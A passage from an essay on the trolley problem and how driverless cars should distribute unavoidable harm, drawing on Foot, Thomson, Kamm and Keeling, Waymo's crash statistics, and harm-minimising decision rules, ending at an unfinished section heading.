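# Fair rules for unavoidable harm: the trolley problem in the design of machines

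## The trolley problem and the question it puts to designers

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may harm one person to save several others. Its name comes from a set of imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley, or tram, is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to do something that kills someone else. Philosophers have argued over these cases since 1967. Engineers and lawyers took them up much later, when companies began building self-driving cars, because someone has to decide in advance how such a car will behave when it cannot avoid a crash.

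A *trolley case* is a choice in which every option harms someone and the options differ in who is harmed or how many people are. *Unavoidable harm* is a broader term for harm, or a serious risk of it, that falls on someone whichever available action the agent takes. The *trolley problem*, as Lawlor points out in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2022), is the problem of explaining judgements that seem to conflict when two cases are compared. He also notes that a solution to it need not provide a method for deciding what to do in any one case, though designers need such a method.

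### Foot's driver

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) introduced the runaway tram as a test case for what people may do when the interests of human beings conflict. The tram's driver can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man. She compared this case with that of a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a certain crime. Nobody knows who committed it, but the judge could save the hostages by framing and executing an innocent man. This would also sacrifice one person to save five, yet it appals most people.

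The Catholic doctrine of double effect offers one explanation. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he merely foresees, even where it would be wrong to aim at the same harm as an end or as a means. The tram driver does not need the man on the side track to die, and would be glad if he found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, whereas the judge needs his victim to die. Foot once found this explanation convincing but came to reject it. In one of her counterexamples, which Thomson (1985) later took up as Hospital in *The Trolley Problem*, doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Making the gas seems wrong even though nobody intends that patient's death.

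Foot instead distinguished negative duties, to refrain from injuring people, from positive duties, to help them (she stretched the latter term to include charity). The driver has a negative duty to both the five and the one, and he cannot keep both, so he "should do the least injury he can". The judge is weighing a negative duty against a positive one. Since people do not in general owe each other help as strictly as they owe each other non-injury, comparing the numbers harmed settles the driver's case but not the judge's. The same distinction applies to her medical cases. A doctor who withholds a scarce drug from one patient, because five others could each live on a fifth of the dose, is choosing whom to help, while a doctor who kills a man for spare parts is injuring one person to help others.

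### Thomson's bystander

Foot's answer depends on who is acting, and in Thomson's best-known case that person is a bystander instead of the driver. The driver has fainted after finding that the brakes don't work. You are standing by the track, next to a switch that would send the trolley onto a spur where one workman stands. If you throw the switch you kill him, and if you don't you let the five die. On Foot's account you should leave the switch alone, because the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to rescue, but Thomson thought you may throw it.

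Thomson then moved the bystander to a footbridge. The trolley is running towards five workmen, and a very large man is leaning over the railing. His body would stop the trolley if the bystander pushed him onto the track. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong. But at the switch, as on the footbridge, the bystander kills one person when he could have let five die, so the difference between killing and letting die cannot explain why people judge the two cases differently.

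Thomson's explanation had two parts. First, the bystander at the switch redirects a threat that will do harm anyway so that it falls on fewer people, which she called a "distributive exemption" from the ban on killing. Second, his means do not in themselves violate anyone's rights. Turning a trolley onto a spur would wrong no one if it somehow missed the workman, whereas shoving a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why this exemption should exist. She also thought that the workman has a real complaint, because the bystander volunteered the workman's life for him. She rejected the reply that track workers accept this risk when they take the job, since nobody asks them to accept it, and turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if the six people were children. The same reasoning underlies the view that passengers who get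 into a driverless car accept whatever it does.

### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew her verdict on the bystander. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, sets out the new argument and disputes it. Thomson imagined a switch that can turn the trolley right, killing the one workman, or left, killing the bystander himself. She held that a person who wants to do a good deed, and could make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not impose it on somebody else. So the bystander may not turn the trolley to the right. Nor does morality require him to give up his life, so he may let the five die. Thomson thought that even without the left-hand track, he could not decently impose on a stranger a sacrifice he would have refused to make. A bystander who would gladly have died for the five would still be killing a man who has not consented to die and has no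 duty to. If this is right, the bystander at the switch is in the same position as the one on the footbridge, and there is no difference between the cases left to explain.

Thomson treated the driver's case differently, using the example of a car whose brakes fail with five people in the street ahead. The driver can go straight on, steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he runs the five down and can't plausibly say he merely let them die. Thomson concluded that he must not kill the five. He ought to steer left, but if he will not, he must steer right.

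Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, argues against inferring what a person is permitted to do from what he can decently do. Someone too selfish to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives cannot decently blacken another person's toenail for that purpose, yet he ought to do it if that were the only way to save the five. Kamm adds cases in which people may impose burdens they would not, and need not, volunteer to bear. A government may draft soldiers although none of them had a duty to enlist. Someone may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it towards another person, even if he would not have done so had the trolley been going to bounce towards him.

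These objections seem to me to give reason to doubt the reversal, but they don't challenge Thomson's claim about the driver. Kamm's other objection does. If a driver must always kill one rather than five, he should be willing to stop his trolley by toppling a man onto the track or by setting off a bomb that kills someone nearby, and Kamm thinks he may do neither.

[Correction to the paragraph above: its first sentence should begin "These objections give good grounds to doubt the reversal, but they leave Thomson's driver standing".]

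A similar limit arises with driverless cars. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a case that Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair devised for their book on these cars. An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small driverless car, with one passenger inside, into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair allow a car to swerve away from a larger group, but they rule out steering the occupied car into the empty one's path.

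Foot, Kamm, and Thomson in both her early and late work all accept that a trolley driver may turn from five people towards one. (Thomson thought John Taurek, who doubted that numbers count, might prefer to toss a coin.) Their views differ on whether a bystander may turn the trolley, so it matters a good deal whether a designer is more like the driver or the bystander.

### From a single choice to a policy

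A programmer isn't driving when a driverless car crashes, but she isn't a mere bystander either, since her company put the car on the road. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* illustrates the difficulty with a trolley driver who is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital when he sees someone stuck on the track. He has to stop, though the passenger will die, because driving on would be doing harm. If a driverless car takes his place, it is harder to say who does the harm. The company looks more like the driver than a bystander, because pedestrians would face no threat from the car if the company hadn't put it on the road, but the comparison is inexact.

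The analogy between the trolley problem and machine design is loose partly because the programmer chooses in advance. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who cannot stop in time and can only choose whom to hit, and argued that a court certainly should not punish him. A programmer, by contrast, has months to think, so she cannot plead panic, and she chooses before anyone knows who the victims will be. Philosophers call a judgement based on people's prospects at that point *ex ante*, and one based on what happens to the people actually harmed *ex post*. The two judgements of the same rule can conflict.

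The programmer is not in danger, either. Thomson's later argument depended on what the bystander would do if he could turn the trolley on himself, but the programmer cannot choose to take the harm herself. Her employer wants to sell cars to the people who will ride in them, so she may be under pressure to favor passengers.

Scale also matters, because an instruction in the software of a hundred thousand cars produces a pattern of outcomes rather than the single event of one driver's swerve. Hölzer points out that a system that reduces the total number of crashes may still shift danger from the people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists, so it does not necessarily distribute harm more fairly.

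A company can publish the rule its cars will follow when harm is unavoidable, or a regulator can require it to, whereas nobody can know beforehand how a human driver will react. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first (Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). Headlines about Mercedes cars killing pedestrians followed. Unlike the workman on the side track in the trolley problem, people who might be hit could object before anyone was harmed.

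### An example with three options

The following crash and its numbers are invented. A driverless car carries one passenger. Two pedestrians have stepped out against a red light, and a cyclist is riding lawfully alongside. The car can brake in its lane, swerve left into the cyclist, or swerve right into a wall. The table gives each person's chance of dying.

| Action | Each pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger |
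|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brake in lane | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve left | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Swerve right | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The layout is close to that of Thomson's car, but the deaths are possible rather than certain, and the people came to be there in different ways. The pedestrians broke a traffic rule, the cyclist did not, and the passenger is the person the car is serving.

This is a *distributive conflict*, in which lowering one person's risk raises another's. Swerving left instead of braking lowers each pedestrian's risk from 0.35 to zero and raises the cyclist's from zero to 0.60. Plenty of safety engineering involves no such conflict. Better brakes would help the pedestrians without raising anyone else's risk, and a designer who can fit them should do so before deciding how to distribute the risk that remains.

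People who argue about a case like this are often answering different questions. One is whether an act is permissible, for example whether this car may swerve at the cyclist here. Foot and Thomson worked on this kind of question, but answering it leaves others open. Kamm holds that even where a bystander may turn the trolley, the man on the side track may turn it back if he can. So an act can be permissible even though the person it endangers has no duty to put up with it.

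Another question is which rule is fair. A *decision rule* is a general instruction, fixed in advance, that selects an action from the facts the machine has. Its fairness depends on how it treats everyone it will affect. Suppose cars met the invented crash a hundred times and always swerved left. About sixty cyclists would die, and no pedestrians or passengers. Perhaps someone could defend that rule, but defending one swerve would not be enough, because the complaint is that the rule always puts the harm on cyclists.

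Designers also face the question of who may set the rule. Kamm remarks that perhaps only a government may impose a military draft. Similarly, a carmaker might have no right to impose even a perfectly fair rule on strangers. One alternative is to let each owner choose, but Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, describe an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller against this. Whatever other owners choose, each owner is safer in a car that protects its occupants above all else. So everyone ends up choosing that setting, including people who would have accepted a less selfish one if others had too, and everyone is worse off than if all the cars had tried to reduce harm overall. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a single setting should be mandatory. Their argument supports having a common rule but does not show which institution should write it. Paulo and Kirchmair,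 whom Hölzer quotes, say that "we the people" should.

### Why the literature is mostly about cars

A trolley case need not involve a car. Nyholm notes that Kamm imagined a preprogrammed ambulance in 1996, and that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen raised the possibility of trolley cases for driverless trains in 2009. But discussion came to focus on cars. According to a literature review that Hölzer cites, the first publication to apply ethical theories to self-driving vehicles appeared in 2014, and newspapers were covering the subject by 2015.

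Part of the reason is that a train can mostly only brake or not, whereas a car can also steer, and it does so among unprotected people. Hübner and White observe that even a faultless self-driving system would have some crashes, because it would share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Real deaths also gave the subject urgency. A Tesla driver died in 2016 with the car's "autopilot" engaged, and in 2018 an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Neither crash was a trolley case. In the Tesla crash, the sensors had failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky.

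Cars are also consumer goods, so the buyer's interests conflict with everyone else's. The psychologists and economists behind the Moral Machine, an online survey, found in related work that people want other people's cars to minimise overall harm but their own car to protect its occupants. The survey showed millions of people cartoon-like pictures of crashes, and its size made the car the standard example far beyond philosophy. Nyholm reports John Harris's criticism that gut reactions to cartoons are no basis for deciding matters of life and death.

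Some philosophers have also doubted the resemblance that made the example popular. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Nyholm and Smids identified three important differences between programming a car for a crash and solving the trolley problem. First, many parties decide the car's behaviour in advance, while the bystander decides alone and on the spot. Second, those parties have to work with risks. Third, they must consider who will be legally and morally responsible afterwards, a question philosophy teachers usually ask their students to set aside.

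## Whether real machines face trolley cases

The differences Nyholm and Smids identified concern the people who program a car. Other critics doubt that the car will ever face a trolley case. Whether they are right depends in large part on the information and options driving software has in the seconds before a crash.

### The last seconds before a crash

A driving system repeats the same cycle many times a second. Software sorts the sensors' measurements into objects such as pedestrians, cyclists and vans, and predicts where each will be a few seconds later. A part of the software called the *trajectory planner* then compares possible paths for the car over the next few seconds and picks one. The car moves a little way along that path and the cycle starts again.

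*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes this with a mathematical model called a partially observed Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process suits a game like chess. The program can observe the whole board, each move changes the board's state, and the program looks for the moves that bring the highest reward in the long run. In the partially observed version, the program has incomplete information, so it works from a *belief*, a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world, and updates it with every new reading. Engineers supply a reward signal, and over many trials the system learns which actions bring the highest expected reward given its belief. Roff expected driverless cars to make heavy use of such models. A company's software may work differently, but its planner will still have to choose actions based on probabilities.

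Some of the uncertainty comes from the equipment. Roff lists the limited range and fidelity of sensors, objects that hide other objects, and delay, since the scene changes while the computer processes the last reading. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. Using more kinds of sensor helps, although a parked van can still hide a child. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough.

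Sensors can't detect other facts at all. Software may guess from a figure's height that it is a child, but nothing in the image shows a person's job, income or dependents. People in other vehicles sit behind glass and headrests, so even their number may be unclear. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, sees no reason to assume that a car will have a definite count of the people at risk, and without one it can't reliably estimate each person's chance of survival.

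A miscount can change which action a rule selects. In the invented crash with two pedestrians, a cyclist and a wall, suppose one pedestrian is walking behind the other and the sensors register only one. Suppose the car is programmed to minimise *expected deaths*, the sum of everyone's probability of dying. Braking then appears to be the best option, with 0.35 expected deaths against 0.50 for the wall and 0.60 for the cyclist. With both pedestrians counted, the figure for braking rises to 0.70, the highest of the three.

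### Are trolley cases too rare to matter?

According to the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018), a trolley-like collision requires a "vanishingly unlikely" combination of circumstances, and such collisions never appear in the news or in court rulings. Automation should make them even rarer.

David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, goes further and calls the trolley problem a myth, according to an August 2026 article on the French motoring site Caradisiac. The article's headline, *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, means "Driverless cars will never choose who must live and die". The argument is that a driverless car could not, in theory, face an accident it cannot prevent, though the site itself questioned this. An interview published by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI,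 attributes a milder position to manufacturers, who would say that they program cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems.

Twohig's reason is too strong. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the crash reports that US operators of driverless cars must file with the federal road-safety agency. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This reflects well on the cars, but it also means that other vehicles often hit them. A car waiting at a red light can't prevent the van behind from hitting it. Such a crash supports Hübner and White's point that even a faultless system would have some crashes, though it isn't a trolley case, because the car may have no other option.

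The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has a better argument, which Keeling reports. If a car is going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice, it can probably just stop. If it is going too fast to stop, it probably lacks the control to decide who gets hit. Physics partly supports this. A car braking hard on a dry road stops in about five metres from 20 miles an hour, but needs nearly fifty metres from 60 miles an hour. Tyres that are using most of their grip to brake also have little left for steering. Still, Himmelreich's argument implies only that such choices are unlikely. Keeling gives an example adapted from Noah Goodall, a transport researcher who has since become a critic of trolley cases. A driverless car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

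Driverless taxis have another way out of some dilemmas because they are often empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, and Jang found that about 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved an empty car. In the invented crash, an empty car could swerve into the wall and wreck only itself. This would no longer be a trolley case, because one option harms nobody. A privately owned car would usually lack this option because its owner would be inside.

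Nobody has counted how often real trolley cases occur. Their absence from the news is weak evidence that they don't happen, because a human driver who swerves in half a second seldom notices having made a choice, and crash reports leave out what else could have happened. It's reasonable to believe that trolley cases are rare, but the evidence doesn't show that they never occur.

### Keeling's defence of imaginary cases

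Keeling defends using trolley cases even if no car ever encounters one. The argument that they are irrelevant because they won't happen assumes that a case matters to design only if cars will encounter it. He rejects this assumption by comparing trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. A trolley case similarly leaves out detail to show how one property of an act, such as whether it kills someone or merely lets him die, affects whether the act is permissible.

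Keeling applies this to a paper by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas won't help engineers build better cars. Keeling agrees about the engineering, but says the complaint is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. Trolley cases can test the claim that avoiding harm is the main goal. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake and let him hit and kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. If only harm counted, the car would have to hit him, but Keeling thinks braking is permissible.

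Many people will share that verdict, and one counterexample is enough to refute the view that only harm matters. But De Freitas and his colleagues called avoiding harm the "main" goal, which is a weaker claim than the one Keeling refutes. Trolley cases are also less useful than the comparison with physics suggests. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law and correct for it, but nobody has a similar way to check whether the verdict about the motorcyclist applies to a real crash in which the software is 70% sure that the object ahead is a motorcyclist. So designers can learn from the example that the difference between killing and letting die may matter, but not how much weight to give it.

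### Does risk change the problem?

Real collisions involve facts that trolley cases usually leave out, such as who created the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that these extra considerations don't cancel the ones that trolley cases isolate. A more serious objection, from Nyholm and Smids, is that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes, so conclusions about deaths that are certain don't carry over to deaths that are only possible.

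Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. Suppose the world might be in any of *n* states, and the software gives each state *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. An action would have some outcome in each state, and that outcome has a moral value *u*ᵢ. The expected value of the action is

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

and the car should take the action with the highest total. In the simplest case there are two states, one in which a pedestrian steps into the road and one in which she stays on the kerb. Sensors and prediction supply the probabilities. They can't supply the values, and in Keeling's view trolley cases help people work those out. Risk adds a problem, but the question of what makes one outcome worse than another remains.

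This seems right, but it works better for some moral considerations than for others. In the invented crash, the cyclist could object to a swerve that puts all the risk on her even if nobody died. Her complaint is about how the risk was distributed, so it can't be tested with a case in which every outcome is certain. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about how they came about, so his formula can include her complaint, but designers would need examples involving risk to decide how much it should count.

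### Rules for a system that learns

Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit a "top-down" design, in which engineers write explicit rules, whereas much modern AI relies on neural networks that learn from examples. Keeling accepts this objection as decisive against philosophers who want the car itself to work through trolley cases. One of them, Derek Leben, proposed that the car compare everyone's chances of survival under each action and choose the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. Keeling thinks that the car would lack the necessary information and that such a rule doesn't fit how engineers build these systems.

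Keeling says trolley cases can help designers understand what matters in a crash without becoming instructions for the car. Utilitarians make a similar distinction between a decision procedure, which is a method for making choices, and a criterion of rightness, which explains why a choice was right. A utilitarian can think that an act is right because of its good consequences and still advise people not to calculate consequences all day. Keeling's example of what trolley cases can teach is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it may be permissible to kill one person if the event that kills him is part of saving a larger number, but not if killing him is merely a means to saving them. Turning the trolley is itself what saves the five, whereas on the footbridge the large man's death is the means. The principle fits Paulo and Kirchmair's view that a driverless car may swerve away from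 a larger group but may not use an occupied car as a barrier.

Roff is less hopeful. To train a learning system on trolley cases, engineers would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of them, and would have to specify the right answers first. "Unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help," she writes, and philosophers don't agree on the answers. She also argues that picturing a single dramatic choice is misleading, because a driving system makes a long sequence of small ones. Patrick Lin defends thought experiments as a way to isolate assumptions, such as whether numbers matter. Roff accepts that philosophers use them this way, but doubts that the method suits cars.

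But her point about right answers applies well beyond trolley cases. Engineers who reward a system for a smooth ride or a short journey have also decided in advance what counts as good. If they use a neural network, they still make that decision when they choose the reward and the training data. Roff wants people to question engineers about these choices. She and Keeling therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think people should examine the values behind the design, but they differ over whether trolley cases help.

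### Morality or politics?

Himmelreich's remaining objection is that trolley cases are about what an individual should do, whereas society has to decide how driverless cars should behave. People disagree about moral principles, so a solution based on one of them is unlikely to be widely accepted, and he argues that society needs a compromise.

Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. If most people endorsed an immoral rule, there would still be a moral reason to reject it. He also does not think the public objects to moral arguments as such, since the case for criminalising theft and murder rests partly on such arguments.

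The comparison with murder doesn't settle much, because nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, while people disagree sharply about whether a car should favour its passenger over a pedestrian. Keeling has shown that moral arguments are relevant to the debate, but not that they can resolve it. He concedes that the problem is partly one of social choice, which matters a lot to a regulator who has to write one rule for people who will go on disagreeing.

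### A car with no crash rule

A carmaker might respond to all this by writing no rule for unavoidable harm, but the car will still do something. If its engineers have simply built it to brake in its lane when it detects danger, the two pedestrians in the invented crash bear all the risk, even if nobody intended that.

Even people who reject the trolley problem describe designs that distribute harm. A post on LexBlog, a legal blog network, argues that no one will ever program a car to kill, since nobody knows before a crash whether it will be fatal, and that driving systems look only for the least dangerous action at the moment. Its example is Google's car, which first avoids pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and finally fixed objects. This order is sensible, but somebody chose it, and it ranks whom to protect.

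The same is true of ordinary driving, which Himmelreich, like Nyholm and Smids, considers a better subject for ethics than trolley cases. One question is how heavily a car should brake as it approaches a crossing where a pedestrian may step out. Braking early delays the passengers and may surprise the driver behind, while braking late leaves the pedestrian at greater risk. Another is where a car in the middle lane should position itself between a lorry and a small hatchback. If its software always moves it slightly away from the lorry, people in hatchbacks will bear a little more risk, which may result in injuries across a whole fleet.

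Simulations suggest that such effects can be sizeable. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) varied whose risk a planner counts. When the planner counted everyone's risk instead of only the car's own, the estimated risk to each of the other road users fell by 8% to 22%, while the car's risk rose slightly. An "altruistic" planner did worst because it put so much risk on the car itself.

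The best answer to Twohig is that the people who design a driverless car's behaviour affect who is more likely to be hurt, whether or not they think of themselves as solving trolley problems. This is true even if the car never picks a victim by name or age and no one at the company ever decides that a particular person should die. Still, trolley cases may not be the best way to study those effects. An engineer would learn more about lane position or braking distance from a simulation.

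### The crash record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company uses police records to compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. By this comparison, its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any reported injury and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death. The rates imply about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance.

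The table gives some of the injury crashes by type.

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

These are Waymo's own figures, though they draw on legally required reports, and the company publishes the underlying data. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles. They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

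The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, and 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places and years. Companies have to report scrapes that an ordinary motorist would ignore, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results for police-reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

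This does not show that driverless cars in general are safer. Waymo was the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so the institute could not calculate a rate for Cruise, Zoox or anyone else. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. The human drivers in it include drunk and distracted ones, so a sober, attentive driver would be a tougher standard.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically reliable result. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the American death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

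Empty cars also affect injury comparisons, because they have fewer people to injure. Jang compared how often crashes above a certain severity led to injury. The share was 28% for driverless cars and 66% for human-driven ones. For driverless cars with someone on board it was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. This concerns the severity of crashes, not their frequency. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

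### Who bears the harm

The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure people less often per mile than the average driver in the same places. They are much weaker evidence of how the remaining harm is distributed.

Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists would make up about 20% of human drivers' injury crashes, and they make up about 13% of Waymo's. These figures give no sign that Waymo has protected its passengers by shifting danger onto those groups. Rear-end crashes, however, account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Jang's results suggest that another vehicle usually ran into the driverless car, but the injured person could have been in either vehicle.

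Waymo's tables can't settle that, because the federal reports record only the worst injury in each crash. In the total for any injury, a crash that bruises one person counts the same as one that hurts four. In September 2026 Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but it calculated this by subtracting its injury crashes from the number expected and assuming at least one injured person in each. The 841 is a net figure, so some people could have been hurt who would have been safe with human drivers, as long as many more were spared.

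A growing fleet can also change who is exposed to crashes. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, although the rate per mile fell. A lower rate would mean fewer crashes overall if the cars replaced human drivers mile for mile, but if they add traffic to a street, its residents may face more crashes even though each mile is safer.

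To tell whether any of these crashes was a trolley case, an investigator would need to know which other paths the car could have taken and whom each would have endangered. Defant mentions a Waymo car that struck a child in January 2026. Waymo's tables classify such a crash by type and severity, but they don't show whether the car could have taken another path.

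## Rules that compare harms: the fewest deaths or the best outcome for the worst-off

A car distributes risk even without a crash rule, so a company might prefer to choose the distribution deliberately. The most obvious rule is to do as little harm as possible, which software can follow by minimizing the total danger to everyone.

### Adding up the harm

Suppose *n* people are at risk. For each action, the software estimates *p*ᵢ, the probability that person *i* comes to harm, and *s*ᵢ, the severity of that harm. The expected harm of the action is

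*H* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

and the harm-minimising rule selects the action with the lowest *H*. If one person could suffer several different injuries, each injury gets its own term.

If only deaths count, every *s*ᵢ is 1 and *H* is the expected number of deaths. In the invented crash, the totals are 0.70 for braking, 0.60 for the cyclist and 0.50 for the wall. So the car hits the wall, and its passenger has an even chance of dying. Over a hundred such crashes, about fifty passengers would die, compared with about seventy pedestrians if the cars braked.

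The rule needs a head count, each person's probability of harm and a scale of severity. It does not factor in that the pedestrians stepped out against a red light while the cyclist was riding lawfully. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that people's moral responsibility must count alongside the size and probability of the harm.

Even without that addition, the scale of severity can decide who is put in danger. Suppose the wall always leaves a surviving passenger with a lasting disability, while pedestrians and cyclists who survive recover fully. If a disability counts as 0.3 of a death, the total for the wall rises to 0.50 + (0.50 × 0.3) = 0.65, and the car hits the cyclist instead. If it counts as 0.1, the total is 0.55 and the car still hits the wall. The car's choice changes at 0.2. Someone has to pick this number, because crash records can show how often people are disabled but not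 how bad a disability is compared with a death.

### The cyclist's helmet

Under the rule that counts only deaths, wearing a good helmet can put the cyclist in danger. If the helmet cuts her chance of dying in the collision from 0.60 to 0.45, her risk falls below the passenger's 0.50 at the wall, so the car swerves into her. Without the helmet, she would have been in no danger from this car. A motorist who buys a sturdier car has the same problem, because a better chance of surviving a collision makes her more likely to be hit.

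One worry is that people will stop protecting themselves. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives a sensible reply to a similar worry about Leben's algorithm, which compares survival chances. Crashes in which a car has to choose between people are rare, and precautions help in all the others, so a cyclist who left her helmet at home to avoid being selected by a driverless car would raise her overall risk.

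Even if nobody ever takes off a helmet because of the rule, the cyclist can still say it is unfair that the car hit her because she had been careful. A designer could meet this complaint by ignoring protective equipment and using the same figure, 0.60, for every cyclist. The car would then hit the wall. Since the true totals are 0.45 deaths for hitting the cyclist and 0.50 for hitting the wall, about five more people would die in every hundred such crashes. Those five would be passengers, who could also object to the rule.

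It is also hard to decide which differences between people the software should take into account. A fit cyclist of twenty-five is more likely to survive a collision than a frail one of eighty, so software that estimates survival accurately will tend to steer towards the young and strong. Although they have taken no special precaution, they have done nothing to deserve the extra risk. Using the same survival estimate for everyone would remove this effect, but more people would die.

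### Taurek and the sum that nobody suffers

The philosopher John Taurek, who Thomson thought might toss a coin in the driver's case, objected to adding up deaths. When five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great. On Taurek's view, five deaths are therefore not worse than one merely because there are more of them.

*Etične in politične dileme programiranja samovoznih avtomobilov za odločanje o neizogibni škodi* (Klampfer, 2022), a Slovenian essay on programming cars for unavoidable harm, sets out an argument in Taurek's spirit for cars that put their passengers first. If more deaths are no worse than fewer, the number of deaths doesn't make it wrong for a car to save its one passenger instead of five pedestrians. If nothing else makes it wrong, people may buy such cars with a clear conscience. Klampfer calls the argument unsound. One weak point is its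 premise that people with equal claims to survive should get an equal chance, which is a reason to toss a coin, since a car that always saves its passenger gives the pedestrians no chance.

T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, suggested a reply to Taurek's own position, in which a coin toss decides. If one person is in danger on each side, tossing a coin would be fair. If a second person is then added to one side and the car still tosses a coin, her presence has made no difference, and she can complain that her life counted for nothing. This gives numbers a role without adding anyone's losses together.

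Scanlon's reply works only where the losses are equal, and in the invented crash they aren't. The passenger would face a 0.50 chance of death if the car hit the wall, while each pedestrian would face a 0.35 chance if it braked. She can point out that she stands to lose more than either of them. Her risk is outweighed only when the two pedestrians' risks are added together to make 0.70, a risk neither of them faces individually.

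A defender of harm minimisation should answer that the sum represents real losses. Over a hundred such crashes, braking would kill about twenty more people than hitting the wall, and each of them would lose a whole life. Taurek could still deny that seventy deaths are worse than fifty. But road engineers who redesign a dangerous junction assume that fewer deaths are better, and few people think they are wrong to. This seems a good enough reason for a rule governing a whole fleet to give some weight to the number of deaths, though it doesn't show that the number is all that matters.

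### Leben's algorithm

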